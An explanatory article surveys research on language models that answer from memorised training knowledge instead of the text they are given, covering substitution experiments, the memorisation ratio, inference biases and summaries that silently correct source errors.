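# Over-reliance on memorised knowledge as a cause of hallucination in language models

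## What does it mean for a model to trust its memory over the text it is given?

A large language model can answer a factual question from what it learned in training or from the text in its prompt. Usually the two agree, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. To test what happens when they conflict, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". When they gave a model the edited passage and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, it still answered "Germany".

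The answer is historically correct but wrong as a reading of the edited passage, which does not support it. Longpre and colleagues call this over-reliance on memorised information and treat it as a cause of hallucination. Hallucination here means output that a model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by the supplied text. The harm is easier to see when the memorised information is out of date. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, use the example of the men's football World Cup, which Argentina won in 2022 before losing the 2026 final to Spain. A model trained before that final has memorised Argentina as the champions. If it still names Argentina when its prompt includes a report of the final, the user gets an outdated answer even though the correct one was in the prompt.

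Current models seldom fail as simply as in the Taiwan case. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one contradicting sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the sentence's answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. The rates fell to about 85% and 84% when the model had already committed to its own answer. Models therefore still sometimes trust their memory over the text, but a single contradicting sentence no longer reliably makes them do so.

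### Memory in the weights, text in the prompt

Developers train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine its output, to make the words that actually came next more probable. The model learns facts this way because they help it predict text. For example, weights that make "Budapest" likely after "The capital of Hungary is" predict text better than weights that do not. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the training text is not labelled true or false, so the model can learn a widely repeated error in the same way as a fact.

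Researchers call the facts held in the weights parametric knowledge, or memory for short. It is a poor sort of archive. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, describe training as lossy compression, and they separate knowledge from verbatim memorisation: reproducing the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is memorisation, while using the fact in any wording is knowledge. To watch knowledge form, they trained small models on invented biographies and tested them on wordings that the models had never seen for the person in question. The models first learned general statistics, such as which attributes are common. Then progress stalled, for longer the more people the data contained, and only afterwards did the models learn which attribute belonged to whom. ("Memorised answer", the usual term in work on conflicts, covers knowledge as well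 as verbatim recall.)

A model can also memorise only a limited amount. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes, far less than the text such a model usually trains on.

Supplied text, or context, changes no weights and affects the model's predictions only while it is in the prompt. In the Taiwan case, the weights raise the probability of "Germany" and the passage raises the probability of "Taiwan", so the model's answer depends on which effect is stronger. The basic mechanism includes no step for deciding which source is more reliable.

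This matters most for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the term for a system that joined a text generator of 400 million parameters to a searchable index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. An operator could update the system by swapping the index, without retraining. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li et al., 2026) describes retrieval as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its weights. In the newer agent systems it reviews, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for, and how often.

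All of this assumes that the model uses the text it is given. Even the original system did not depend entirely on its documents. On one standard set of questions, it answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues reasonably count this as an advantage. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the documents, but where they came from the weights, the system was doing what the Taiwan model did, except that its answers were correct.

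In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on facts that had changed after the models were trained. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, with web search on, whether Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. The error can't be clearly attributed to the model trusting its memory over the text, because it never opened a page and the old article agreed with the old answer.

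A follow-up test comes closer to showing a model trusting its memory over the text it is given. On about 50 sports claims, Walters and colleagues compared models that had to find the right page among search results with the same models when the page was already in the prompt. With the page in the prompt, endorsements of the outdated claim fell from 14 to 0 for gemma-4-31b and from 16 to 8 for the smaller qwen3-8b. In those eight cases, qwen3-8b endorsed the outdated claim even though the current answer was in the prompt, but the wording of the question may have contributed, since it repeated the outdated claim.

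### Three kinds of conflict

A knowledge conflict occurs when the supplied text and the model's memory give different answers to the same question. To establish one, an experimenter has to find out what the model remembers, usually by asking the question without any text and recording the reply, called the closed-book answer. Without this step, the results can be misleading. Fouilhé and colleagues found that GPT-2 models, and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name the author of any book in their test set, even without a conflict. When such a model repeats a false author from the prompt, it has no memory of the true author to override, so the repetition shows little about whether it relies more on memory or on the text.

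*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a widely used survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), distinguishes three kinds of conflict. The one discussed here is context-memory conflict, in which the text contradicts the model's memory. According to the survey, its two main causes are changes in the world since training and misinformation in the text. The model should trust the text in the World Cup example, but it may be right to trust its memory when the text contains a planted falsehood.

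Retrieved texts can also conflict with each other, as when two articles give different dates for one event. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) covers six types of conflict, including misinformation, changes over time and differences of perspective, in 5,781 test items. The seven models it tested handled these conflicts poorly and tended to favour whichever evidence came earlier. Memory can still influence which text a model trusts because, as Jeripity Venkata notes, models tend to prefer the passage that matches what they have memorised.

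Finally, a model's memory can be inconsistent. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes this as a model giving different responses to similar inputs, mainly because its training data conflicted. Some facts are more prone to this than others. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) distinguish static facts, such as who Elizabeth II's father was, from temporal facts, which change, and disputable facts, which depend on viewpoint. They found that supplied text was less effective at updating facts on which memory was divided, though one might expect these to be easier to update. For such facts, a model may have no single memorised answer, since rephrasing the question may produce a different one.

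Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in the documents that real searches return, and that artificial test sets exaggerate how strongly models resist supplied text.

### Unfaithful answers and false answers

The answer "Germany" was true but did not match the text, so truth and consistency with the text need separate names. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness as consistency with a given source, whether or not the result is correct, and factuality as correspondence with the real world. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful.

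Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", it has hallucinated under the paper's definition. A model trained on data up to 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games has not, because its answer agrees with its training data. OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, so "Tokyo" would be a hallucination under its definition and "Paris" would not. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

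Crossing the state of the memory with the state of the text gives four situations.

| | Text right | Text wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | Normally no conflict: the shared answer is true and faithful | Memorised answer: true but unfaithful. Context answer: faithful but false |
| **Memory wrong** | Memorised answer: false and unfaithful. Context answer: true and faithful | If the two differ, memorised answer: false and unfaithful. Context answer: faithful but false |

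Answering from memory instead of the text is clearly an error when memory is wrong and the text is right, as in the World Cup example. When memory is right and the text is wrong, the memorised answer is correct for a user who wants the truth but wrong for one who wants to know what the document contains. When both are wrong, both answers are false, and the memorised one is also unfaithful to the text.

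*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions, using documents altered to contain errors ranging from subtle to absurd. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which the original document gave as 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. With the original document, it corrected its answer to 30 mg. With a version altered to read 3 mg, it went back to 20 mg, which was wrong and did not appear in the document.

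Across the whole test, Claude Opus gave its memorised answer 58.5% of the time when only memory was right, and 4.2% of the time when only the text was right. For GPT-4o the figures were 32.7% and 4.1%. Both models therefore relied on memory far more often when it was right. Confidence seems to be part of the reason. The lower the probability a model assigned to its own answer, the more likely it was to adopt the document's, and models probably assign lower probabilities to wrong memories on average.

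The Taiwan experiment edits the text to contradict what the model correctly remembers, whereas the practical worry is mostly that a model will ignore correct text because its memory is out of date. How often a model answers "Germany" therefore doesn't directly measure how often it would miss a correction. Longpre and colleagues still count "Taiwan" as the desired output, because they think a system built to read retrieved documents should report what those documents contain. Sun, Bai and Dredze object in *Task Matters* that this assumes every task should rely on the passage. When a model should disregard a passage is a separate question.

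### The memorisation ratio

The standard measure for such tests also comes from Longpre and colleagues. They keep only the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, replace the answer in each passage with another name, date or number, and sort the new replies into three groups: the original answer, the substitute, and anything else. If p_o is the share of original (memorised) answers and p_s the share of substitute (context) answers, the memorisation ratio is

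M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Suppose a model receives 200 edited passages and returns 50 memorised answers, 110 context answers and 40 others. The ratio excludes the 40 others, so it is 50 / (50 + 110), or 31%, although memorised answers make up 25% of all 200 replies. A second model that returned 25 memorised answers, 55 context answers and 120 others would also score 31%, even though most of its replies matched neither source.

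That remainder can be large. Wu and colleagues report it separately, and for Llama-3 it was 26% of replies when only the model's memory was right. It also contains different kinds of reply. Longpre and colleagues read 40 "other" replies to passages in which they had swapped the answer for another of the same type. In 19 of them the model had made something up. For example, when the edited passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", the model answered "the oiled bird". Another eight were the original or substitute answer in slightly different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". Those eight should have counted in the ratio, but the scoring left them out because it used exact string matching.

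## How was this over-reliance first measured?

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) reported an early sign of the problem. It tested a system that wrote paragraph-length answers from retrieved documents and did well on a public leaderboard. Replacing those documents with random ones barely changed the quality of the answers, so the system evidently made little use of what it retrieved. The experiment didn't show what the system would do with a document that contradicted its memory.

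The substitution test behind the Taiwan example measures this over-reliance. Longpre and colleagues at Apple and the University of California, Irvine, presented the test in November 2021 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

### Editing the passages

Each test case starts as a question q, its answer a, and a passage c that contains the answer. The software replaces every occurrence of a in the passage with a new answer a′. This produces a test case (q, a′, c′), where c′ is the edited passage and a′ is now the correct answer. The researchers ran spaCy, an open-source language tool, over the answers and kept only questions whose answer named a person, date, number, organisation or place. The tool also linked each answer to its entry in Wikidata, a public database that lists alternative names for things.

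They made four kinds of substitution. Take the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", with a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates. A same-type substitution replaces him with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as the fashion designer Mary Quant. This is the main test, and the one used in the Taiwan passage. A different-type substitution makes the passage deliberately nonsensical by having the United Nations guard the gates. A popularity substitution uses a replacement from Wikidata, such as John Wayne, whose Wikipedia page gets a chosen number of monthly views. An alias substitution only changes "Saint Peter" to "Simon Peter", so nothing in the passage contradicts the model's memory and either name is correct.

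Automatic editing can damage a passage, so people graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind for fluency and correctness. For fluency, they judged whether the replacement was grammatical in the sentence. For correctness, they highlighted the answer to the question in the edited passage, and the researchers checked whether it was the replacement.

| Substitution | Replacement for "Saint Peter" | Fluent | Correct |
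|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98% | 91% |
| Same type | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Different type | the United Nations | 16% | not measured |
| Popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Alias | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |

When the answer in a passage was replaced with another of the same type, human readers picked something other than the expected answer 18% of the time, twice as often as with the original passages. The edit itself is therefore sometimes the cause when a model fails to give the substitute answer.

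### The readers and their questions

Question-answering systems of the time usually paired a retriever, which finds passages, with a reader, which answers from them. The main reader in these experiments was T5, a family of text-generating models from Google. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on one of two question sets, Natural Questions or NewsQA, with a single retrieved passage for each question. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches whose answers appear in Wikipedia. NewsQA consists of questions about news stories, with answers that are more likely to change over time.

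For the tests, the researchers bypassed the retriever and gave the reader a passage that contained the answer, first in its original form and then edited. They scored only questions that the reader had answered correctly from the original passage. A correct answer doesn't show that the reader had memorised it, because the reader may have found it in the passage, and the experiments include no closed-book test.

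The researchers could, however, choose questions that the reader was more or less likely to have memorised. Some came from the reader's own training set, and others from the development set, which was held back from training but still overlapped with it. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, had found that 63.6% of the test answers in Natural Questions also occurred as training answers, and that 32.5% of the test questions had a near-duplicate in training. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" closely matched the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie". A model working without documents answered 67.6% of the repeated questions correctly but only 0.8% of those whose answers were new.

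Longpre and colleagues split their development questions into familiar ones, whose answers also occurred in training, and unfamiliar ones, whose answers did not. They also tested each reader on questions from the dataset it had not trained on.

### How often the readers kept the old answer

A reader that relied entirely on the passage would always give the substitute answer. The Natural Questions reader rarely gave it more than half the time, and gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. The NewsQA reader gave the substitute much less often, and the original answer up to 75% of the time.

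The memorisation ratio for the Natural Questions reader was 29.5% on training questions, 27.1% on familiar development questions, 9.3% on NewsQA and 1.5% on unfamiliar development questions. A poster by Longpre and colleagues describes the 29.5% as a share "of time", which overstates it because the ratio excludes the many replies that matched neither answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) breaks down a ratio of 27% from the same experiments into 17% original answers and 47% substitutes, which leaves 36% of replies matching neither.

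The gap between 29.5% and 1.5% suggests that T5 memorised most of this knowledge during fine-tuning on the same or similar questions, not during its earlier training on general text. The 29.5% is therefore a poor guide to current general-purpose models, which have not been fine-tuned on the test questions in this way.

The 1.5% is also hard to interpret without closed-book answers. The reader may have relied on the passage when a question was unfamiliar, or it may have had no memorised answer to give, like the small models that Fouilhé and colleagues asked about book authors.

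### Larger readers and worse retrievers

To test the effect of size, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 60 million, 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on Natural Questions. On training questions and familiar development questions, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest, with no sign of levelling off. Among the largest models, it also rose on unfamiliar questions. Part of the increase may occur because larger models memorise more of the answers they are trained on. Fouilhé and colleagues have since found a link between size and memorised answers across 31 models, though its strength varies a lot between model families.

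The retriever used in training also mattered, even though it played no part in the tests. The researchers used dense passage retrieval, which compares learned numerical representations of questions and passages, and TF-IDF, which matches words and gives rare ones more weight. They trained some readers on the top-ranked passage and others on lower-ranked ones, and recorded how often the passages contained the answer. Readers had higher memorisation ratios when their training passages contained the answer less often.

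The over-reliance plausibly comes from how readers are trained. If a training passage lacks the answer, the reader can produce it only from memory, so training strengthens memory rather than use of the passage. Readers trained on passages chosen to contain the answer relied least on memory. Longpre and colleagues didn't consider this a practical solution, because collecting such passages for every question costs too much.

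Chen and colleagues noted that this result also limits how widely the main figures apply, because most retrieval systems train on many passages at once and the answer is usually among them. They repeated the test with Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based reader that can take 100 passages, and replaced the answer in every passage it received. When they trained and tested it with one passage per question, that passage contained the answer 48.5% of the time and the memorisation ratio was 14.1%. With 100 passages, the answer was present 88.7% of the time and the ratio was 3.6%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using 100 passages instead of one lowered the ratio from 34.8% to 8.5%.

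Their results also show that the training passages mattered more than the number of passages in the test. A reader trained with 100 passages but tested with only one had a ratio of 1.5% on Natural Questions and 13.3% on TriviaQA, both lower than those of a reader trained with one passage. Much of the over-reliance that Longpre and colleagues measured therefore seems to come from training readers on a single passage that often lacked the answer.

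Another way to block memorised answers is to restrict the model to copying from the passage. Longpre and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa, a model from Facebook, that answers by marking a stretch of words in the passage. It can't output a name that the passage doesn't contain, so its memorisation ratio was close to zero. But it did not always find the substitute answer. At least 15% of its replies, and 27% on NewsQA, matched neither the original answer nor the substitute, although it had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit.

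### Famous names, numbers and nonsense

The choice of replacement also affected the results. For questions about people, Longpre and colleagues sorted everyone in Wikidata into five equal groups by Wikipedia page views, then made five versions of each passage, each with a name from a different group. On training questions and familiar development questions, the reader gave the substitute more often when the name was popular, and gave the original answer or something else more often when it was obscure. On unfamiliar questions, the name's popularity made little difference.

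On familiar material, the reader was more likely to accept a nonsense substitute if the original answer was the name of a person, place or organisation, and more likely to keep the original if it was a date or number. When a name replaced a date or number, the reader kept the original at least 83% of the time.

It is harder to call the memorised answer a mistake here, because a passage that gives a person's name where the question asks for a year is obviously faulty, and there is good reason for a reader model not to repeat it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this behaviour might partly protect a system if someone plants plainly false documents in its search index. That protection would be narrow, though, because on unfamiliar questions the model seldom gave the original answer, even when the replacement was absurd.

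### Replies that matched neither answer

Besides the 40 replies to same-type edits described earlier, Longpre and colleagues read 40 for each of two other kinds of substitution and 40 from the reader that could only copy. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are:

| Kind of reply | Same type | Different type | Alias | Same type, copying reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer in other words | 3 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
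| Substitute in other words | 5 | 3 | – | 10 |
| Another correct answer | 5 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Wrong words from the passage | 7 | 9 | 11 | 26 |
| Made up | 19 | 26 | 6 | – |
| Something else | 1 | 0 | 6 | – |

Made-up answers were most common after nonsense edits. Memory therefore does not fully protect a model from absurd text, since the model sometimes avoided the absurd answer but gave a made-up one instead.

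Some of the other replies were reasonable. One edit made a woman called Abby a graduate of "Canberra" but left in the statement that she had earned her master's at Georgia State. When the question was where she went to college, the reader's answer was Georgia State. Another edit left the United States with "1000 sq metres farmers" and 757,900 agricultural workers. The reader's answer for the number of farmers was 757,900, which is wrong but is a number of people, unlike "1000 sq metres".

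The alias edits didn't change the meaning of the passage, so they should have caused no trouble, but the reader gave neither name at least 15% of the time. In the sample, 16 of 40 such replies were the original answer in slightly different words, so strict scoring explains a good part of this apparent instability.

Longpre and colleagues also checked whether conflicts lowered the reader's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer. If the edits made no difference, confidence would be lower on the edited passage about half the time. On training questions, it was lower 74.2% of the time. The figure was 63.3% when the reader gave the original answer, 69.9% when it gave the substitute, and 87.1% when it gave neither.

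A system could therefore decline to answer when its confidence is low. Longpre and colleagues point out that this only replaces wrong answers with no answers, and the reader model still ignores its passage. On training questions, it would also work worst for memorised answers, because the model's confidence in them fell least often. The experiment also compares confidence on a passage before and after an edit. A deployed system sees only one version, so it would need a fixed confidence threshold, which the researchers did not test.

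### Training on edited passages

If poor passages teach a reader to ignore its text, edited passages might teach it to use the text, because the answer that training rewards then appears only there. Longpre and colleagues took the retrieved passages in the Natural Questions training set that contained the answer, replaced the answer in each with another of the same type, and added these edited examples to the originals, making the training set 25% larger. They then measured the memorisation ratio again, along with the share of questions that the reader answered correctly from unedited passages.

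| Questions | Memorisation ratio | Correct answers, unedited passages |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| Familiar development | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| Unfamiliar development | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

The fall from 29.5% to 2.6% is the most striking result, but the reader had by then been trained on edited versions of some of the same questions. The fall on NewsQA is better evidence that what it learned carries over to new material. The remedy also lowered the reader's accuracy by 6.0 points on its own training questions, where memory had helped (the paper prints 5.0, but its own figures give 6.0).

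Accuracy rose by 7.1 points on unfamiliar questions and by 4.4 points on NewsQA. The gain on unfamiliar questions was possible even though their memorisation ratio had been only 1.5%, because that ratio covers only questions the reader already answered correctly. An overall gain has to come from questions it used to get wrong, and on those the edited examples presumably taught it to look for the answer in the passage instead of guessing.

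*DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) applied this training method to the 11-billion-parameter T5, whose accuracy on edited passages rose from 66.8% to 79.6%. Adding examples with an empty or random passage, for which the correct reply was "unanswerable", raised it further to 85.0%, while accuracy on unedited passages ended a point lower than with ordinary training, at 78.3%. After training with unanswerable examples but no edited passages, the model recognised that a random passage did not contain the answer only 27.7% of the time, compared with 99.3% after training with both.

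The right way to handle an irrelevant passage depends on the model's purpose. Aharoni and colleagues trained their model to decline to answer from such a passage. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) also mixes edited and irrelevant passages into the training data for T5 and Google's PaLM, but it trains the models to ignore irrelevant text and answer from memory.

The method has since been used on a larger scale, but its original weaknesses remain. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) used it to build 99,094 examples for training and testing models. It started with 174,640 questions and dropped 43% of them, most often because the software didn't recognise the answer as a named entity, as with yes-or-no answers and descriptive phrases. Some of the remaining edits are implausible. In one passage, the software changed "Chicago" to "Amritsar" throughout, which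 moved the actor David Soul's birthplace to "Amritsar, Illinois" and renamed the local baseball team the Amritsar White Sox.

Leftover details of this kind can distort the measurement by giving a model evidence against the edited answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a passage that called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and it answered "Washington D.C." The models they tested were much more likely to follow contradicting passages that were coherent throughout. Substitution tests may therefore count some reactions to incoherent passages as reliance on memory. The fluency check by Longpre and colleagues could easily miss this problem, because it tested whether the new answer was grammatical, not whether it fitted the rest of the passage.

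## How does reliance on memory produce hallucinations?

The answer in a substitution test is a single name, date or number, so reliance on memory mostly shows up as a wrong answer. In summaries, document analysis and grading, it also produces other errors, some of which are hard to notice because what the model writes is true.

### Old answers and added details

In the simplest case, as in the World Cup example, the model gives the answer it memorised instead of the one in the text. This also happens in tasks that involve no question. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, asked models to turn short database records into sentences. One record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the historical date, although the prompt required it to keep every value exactly. It also rejected 1848 as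 the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, saying that Kryl had not been born yet.

A model can also add a remembered detail that the text doesn't mention, even without a knowledge conflict. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about George Washington crossing the Delaware River in December 1776. The output repeats the sentence and adds that the city of Washington later became the nation's capital. The addition is true, but anyone who takes the output for a restatement will think the source mentioned it.

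Additions from memory matter most when the text is supposed to be the only authority. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a system that answers questions from a company's HR rulebook. The system might answer with rules from the model's training data, and the user would mistake them for the company's own. The paper's experiments tested a simpler version of this error.

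### Accepting a conclusion because it is familiar

McKenna and colleagues used a task called natural language inference, in which a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube". The reverse doesn't hold, since a company can come to own something without buying it. The correct answer doesn't depend on whether Google really owns YouTube, so a model that answers "entailed" because it has memorised the hypothesis as true is reporting support that the premise doesn't give.

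Researchers tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on 1,784 pairs of statements from the Levy/Holt dataset, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. To find out what each model remembered, they showed it each hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They called a hypothesis "attested" if the model answered "true".

With the original premises, GPT-3.5 replied "entailed" for 77.6% of attested hypotheses and 63.6% of the others. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because true hypotheses may come with supporting premises more often. The researchers therefore replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one that fitted the same kinds of names. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. The replacement removes the support without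 changing the hypothesis or what the model remembers about it. The correct reply is then always "not entailed", so every "entailed" reply is a false positive.

LLaMA-65B made this error 1.9 times as often when it had rated the hypothesis as true. The ratio was 2.0 for PaLM-540B and 2.2 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's error rate was 41.3% when it had rated the hypothesis as true and 18.8% otherwise. Telling it to ignore whether the statements were true lowered these rates to 39.0% and 17.6%, but the ratio stayed at 2.2. LLaMA and PaLM had received no post-training, so the bias must already arise in the initial next-word training.

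McKenna and colleagues checked the random premises by hand and found that 9.6% did entail the hypothesis, so some of the "false positives" were correct. These pairs inflate the error rates, but they could explain much of the gap only if they were concentrated among the attested hypotheses.

The second experiment changed the names but kept the logic the same. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", just as "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith apples" entails "Helsinki exports Granny Smith apples". If a model draws the inference from the words, new names should make no difference. The table gives each model's recall, the percentage of real entailments it affirmed.

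| Names in the statements | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders such as "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare real names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Frequent real names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

GPT-3.5 affirmed 92.3% of the entailments with the original names but 55.3% when frequent names replaced them. McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names to look up memorised facts, so replacing the names stops them from finding those facts. The experiment supports this explanation, but its errors are missed entailments rather than hallucinations, so it doesn't show how often memory leads a model to claim support that doesn't exist. The effect was also weaker on RTE-1, an older and more varied test, where GPT-3.5's recall fell from 96.5% to 80.5% and LLaMA's only from 52.5% to 51.5%.

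The researchers also found a bias that doesn't depend on remembering facts. Models tended to reply "entailed" when the verb phrase in the premise was rarer in ordinary text than the one in the hypothesis. This is often a good guess. For example, "consists chiefly of" is rarer than "contains", and whiskey that consists chiefly of alcohol does contain alcohol. To test this bias alone, the researchers used random premises with placeholder names, so the models had almost nothing to recognise. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM still made 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as many false positives when the premise had the rarer phrase. Some errors that look like reliance on memorised facts may therefore come from word frequency.

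Reliance on memory could severely reduce accuracy, though the size of the drop evidently depends a lot on the test as well as the model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on Levy/Holt pairs where relying on its memory of the hypothesis would give the right answer, and 10.8 where it would give the wrong one. PaLM's score fell from 79.1 to 31.5 in the same comparison, but only from 87.1 to 83.4 on RTE-1.

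### Later work on familiar conclusions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, used the bias to improve inference by rewriting a premise into several versions that the model recognises as true, asking the model about each one and combining the answers. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning models on inferences that are logically valid but contrary to fact, where memorised facts don't help.

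Training on that data strengthened the word-frequency bias. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, split the Levy/Holt pairs by whether word frequency pointed to the right answer. After training, Llama-3-8B's score rose from 74.0 to 85.2 on pairs where it did, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 on the rest. The other three models showed the same pattern, though the gap between the two groups grew only slightly for Llama-3-70B. A model's average score can therefore improve even if the model gets no better at the cases where its shortcut fails.

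Researchers have found a similar bias with syllogisms, short arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies in which models accepted plausible conclusions as valid regardless of whether they followed from the premises. The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that current models judge logical form very well and plausibility poorly, the reverse of what people tend to do.

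*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that measured the bias directly. The competition used 960 syllogisms, balanced for validity and believability. The score was accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)), where CE is the "content effect", the influence of believability on a system's replies. A system therefore kept its full accuracy score only if believability had no influence.

### Correcting what should stay as written

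Some tasks require a model to reproduce mistakes. Suppose a teacher asks for a summary of a student's essay that calls Confucius "a US philosopher of the Civil War period". If the model corrects this to a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, the summary misrepresents the essay and the teacher never learns of the mistake. Li and colleagues, who give this example, call the model's error harmful factuality hallucination. They point to law, medicine and scientific research as fields where a document's errors must be preserved so that people can analyse them.

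To measure harmful factuality, the researchers took 1,000 Wikipedia texts, replaced names in them and asked eight models for summaries. They used two replacement methods. One adds random noise to a numerical representation of the name and substitutes the nearest word in a fixed vocabulary. The other asks a language model for a different name of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. A summary counts as harmful factuality if it contains the original name and not the replacement.

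The published rates look low because they are shares of all the replaced names, including the roughly four-fifths that the GPT models left out of their summaries and so could not correct. The table also gives the rate among names that the summaries mentioned, in either the original or the replaced form, calculated from the same results.

| Model | Nearest-word edits: all names | Mentioned names | Model-written edits: all names | Mentioned names |
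|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 25% | 1.9% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 13% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

When GPT-4o's summary mentioned a replaced name at all, it restored the original without saying so about a third of the time after nearest-word edits and a tenth of the time after model-written ones. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary mistakes. The nearest-word method replaces a whole name with a single word, so the result can read oddly, and Xie and colleagues had found that models resist incoherent passages. The study also has no closed-book test, so some of the restored names may come from clues left in the text.

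Li and colleagues conclude that larger models do this more, although o4-mini, which OpenAI marketed as a small model, had the highest rate. They also report that GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of names from the first quarter of a text but only 1.0% from the last quarter. Much of that difference arises because summaries drop later names. When they asked for a rephrasing, which has to keep more of the text, the rates were 18.0% and 13.7%. Among the names that the rephrasing mentioned, they were 22% and 21%.

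Telling GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to use only the given text roughly halved their error. A model can also correct a mistake openly. When given a sentence that calls Kilimanjaro the world's highest mountain, one model replied that the highest is "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro". The study puts such cases in a different category because both names appear in the output. An open correction is still a poor summary, but it at least alerts the user to an error in the source.

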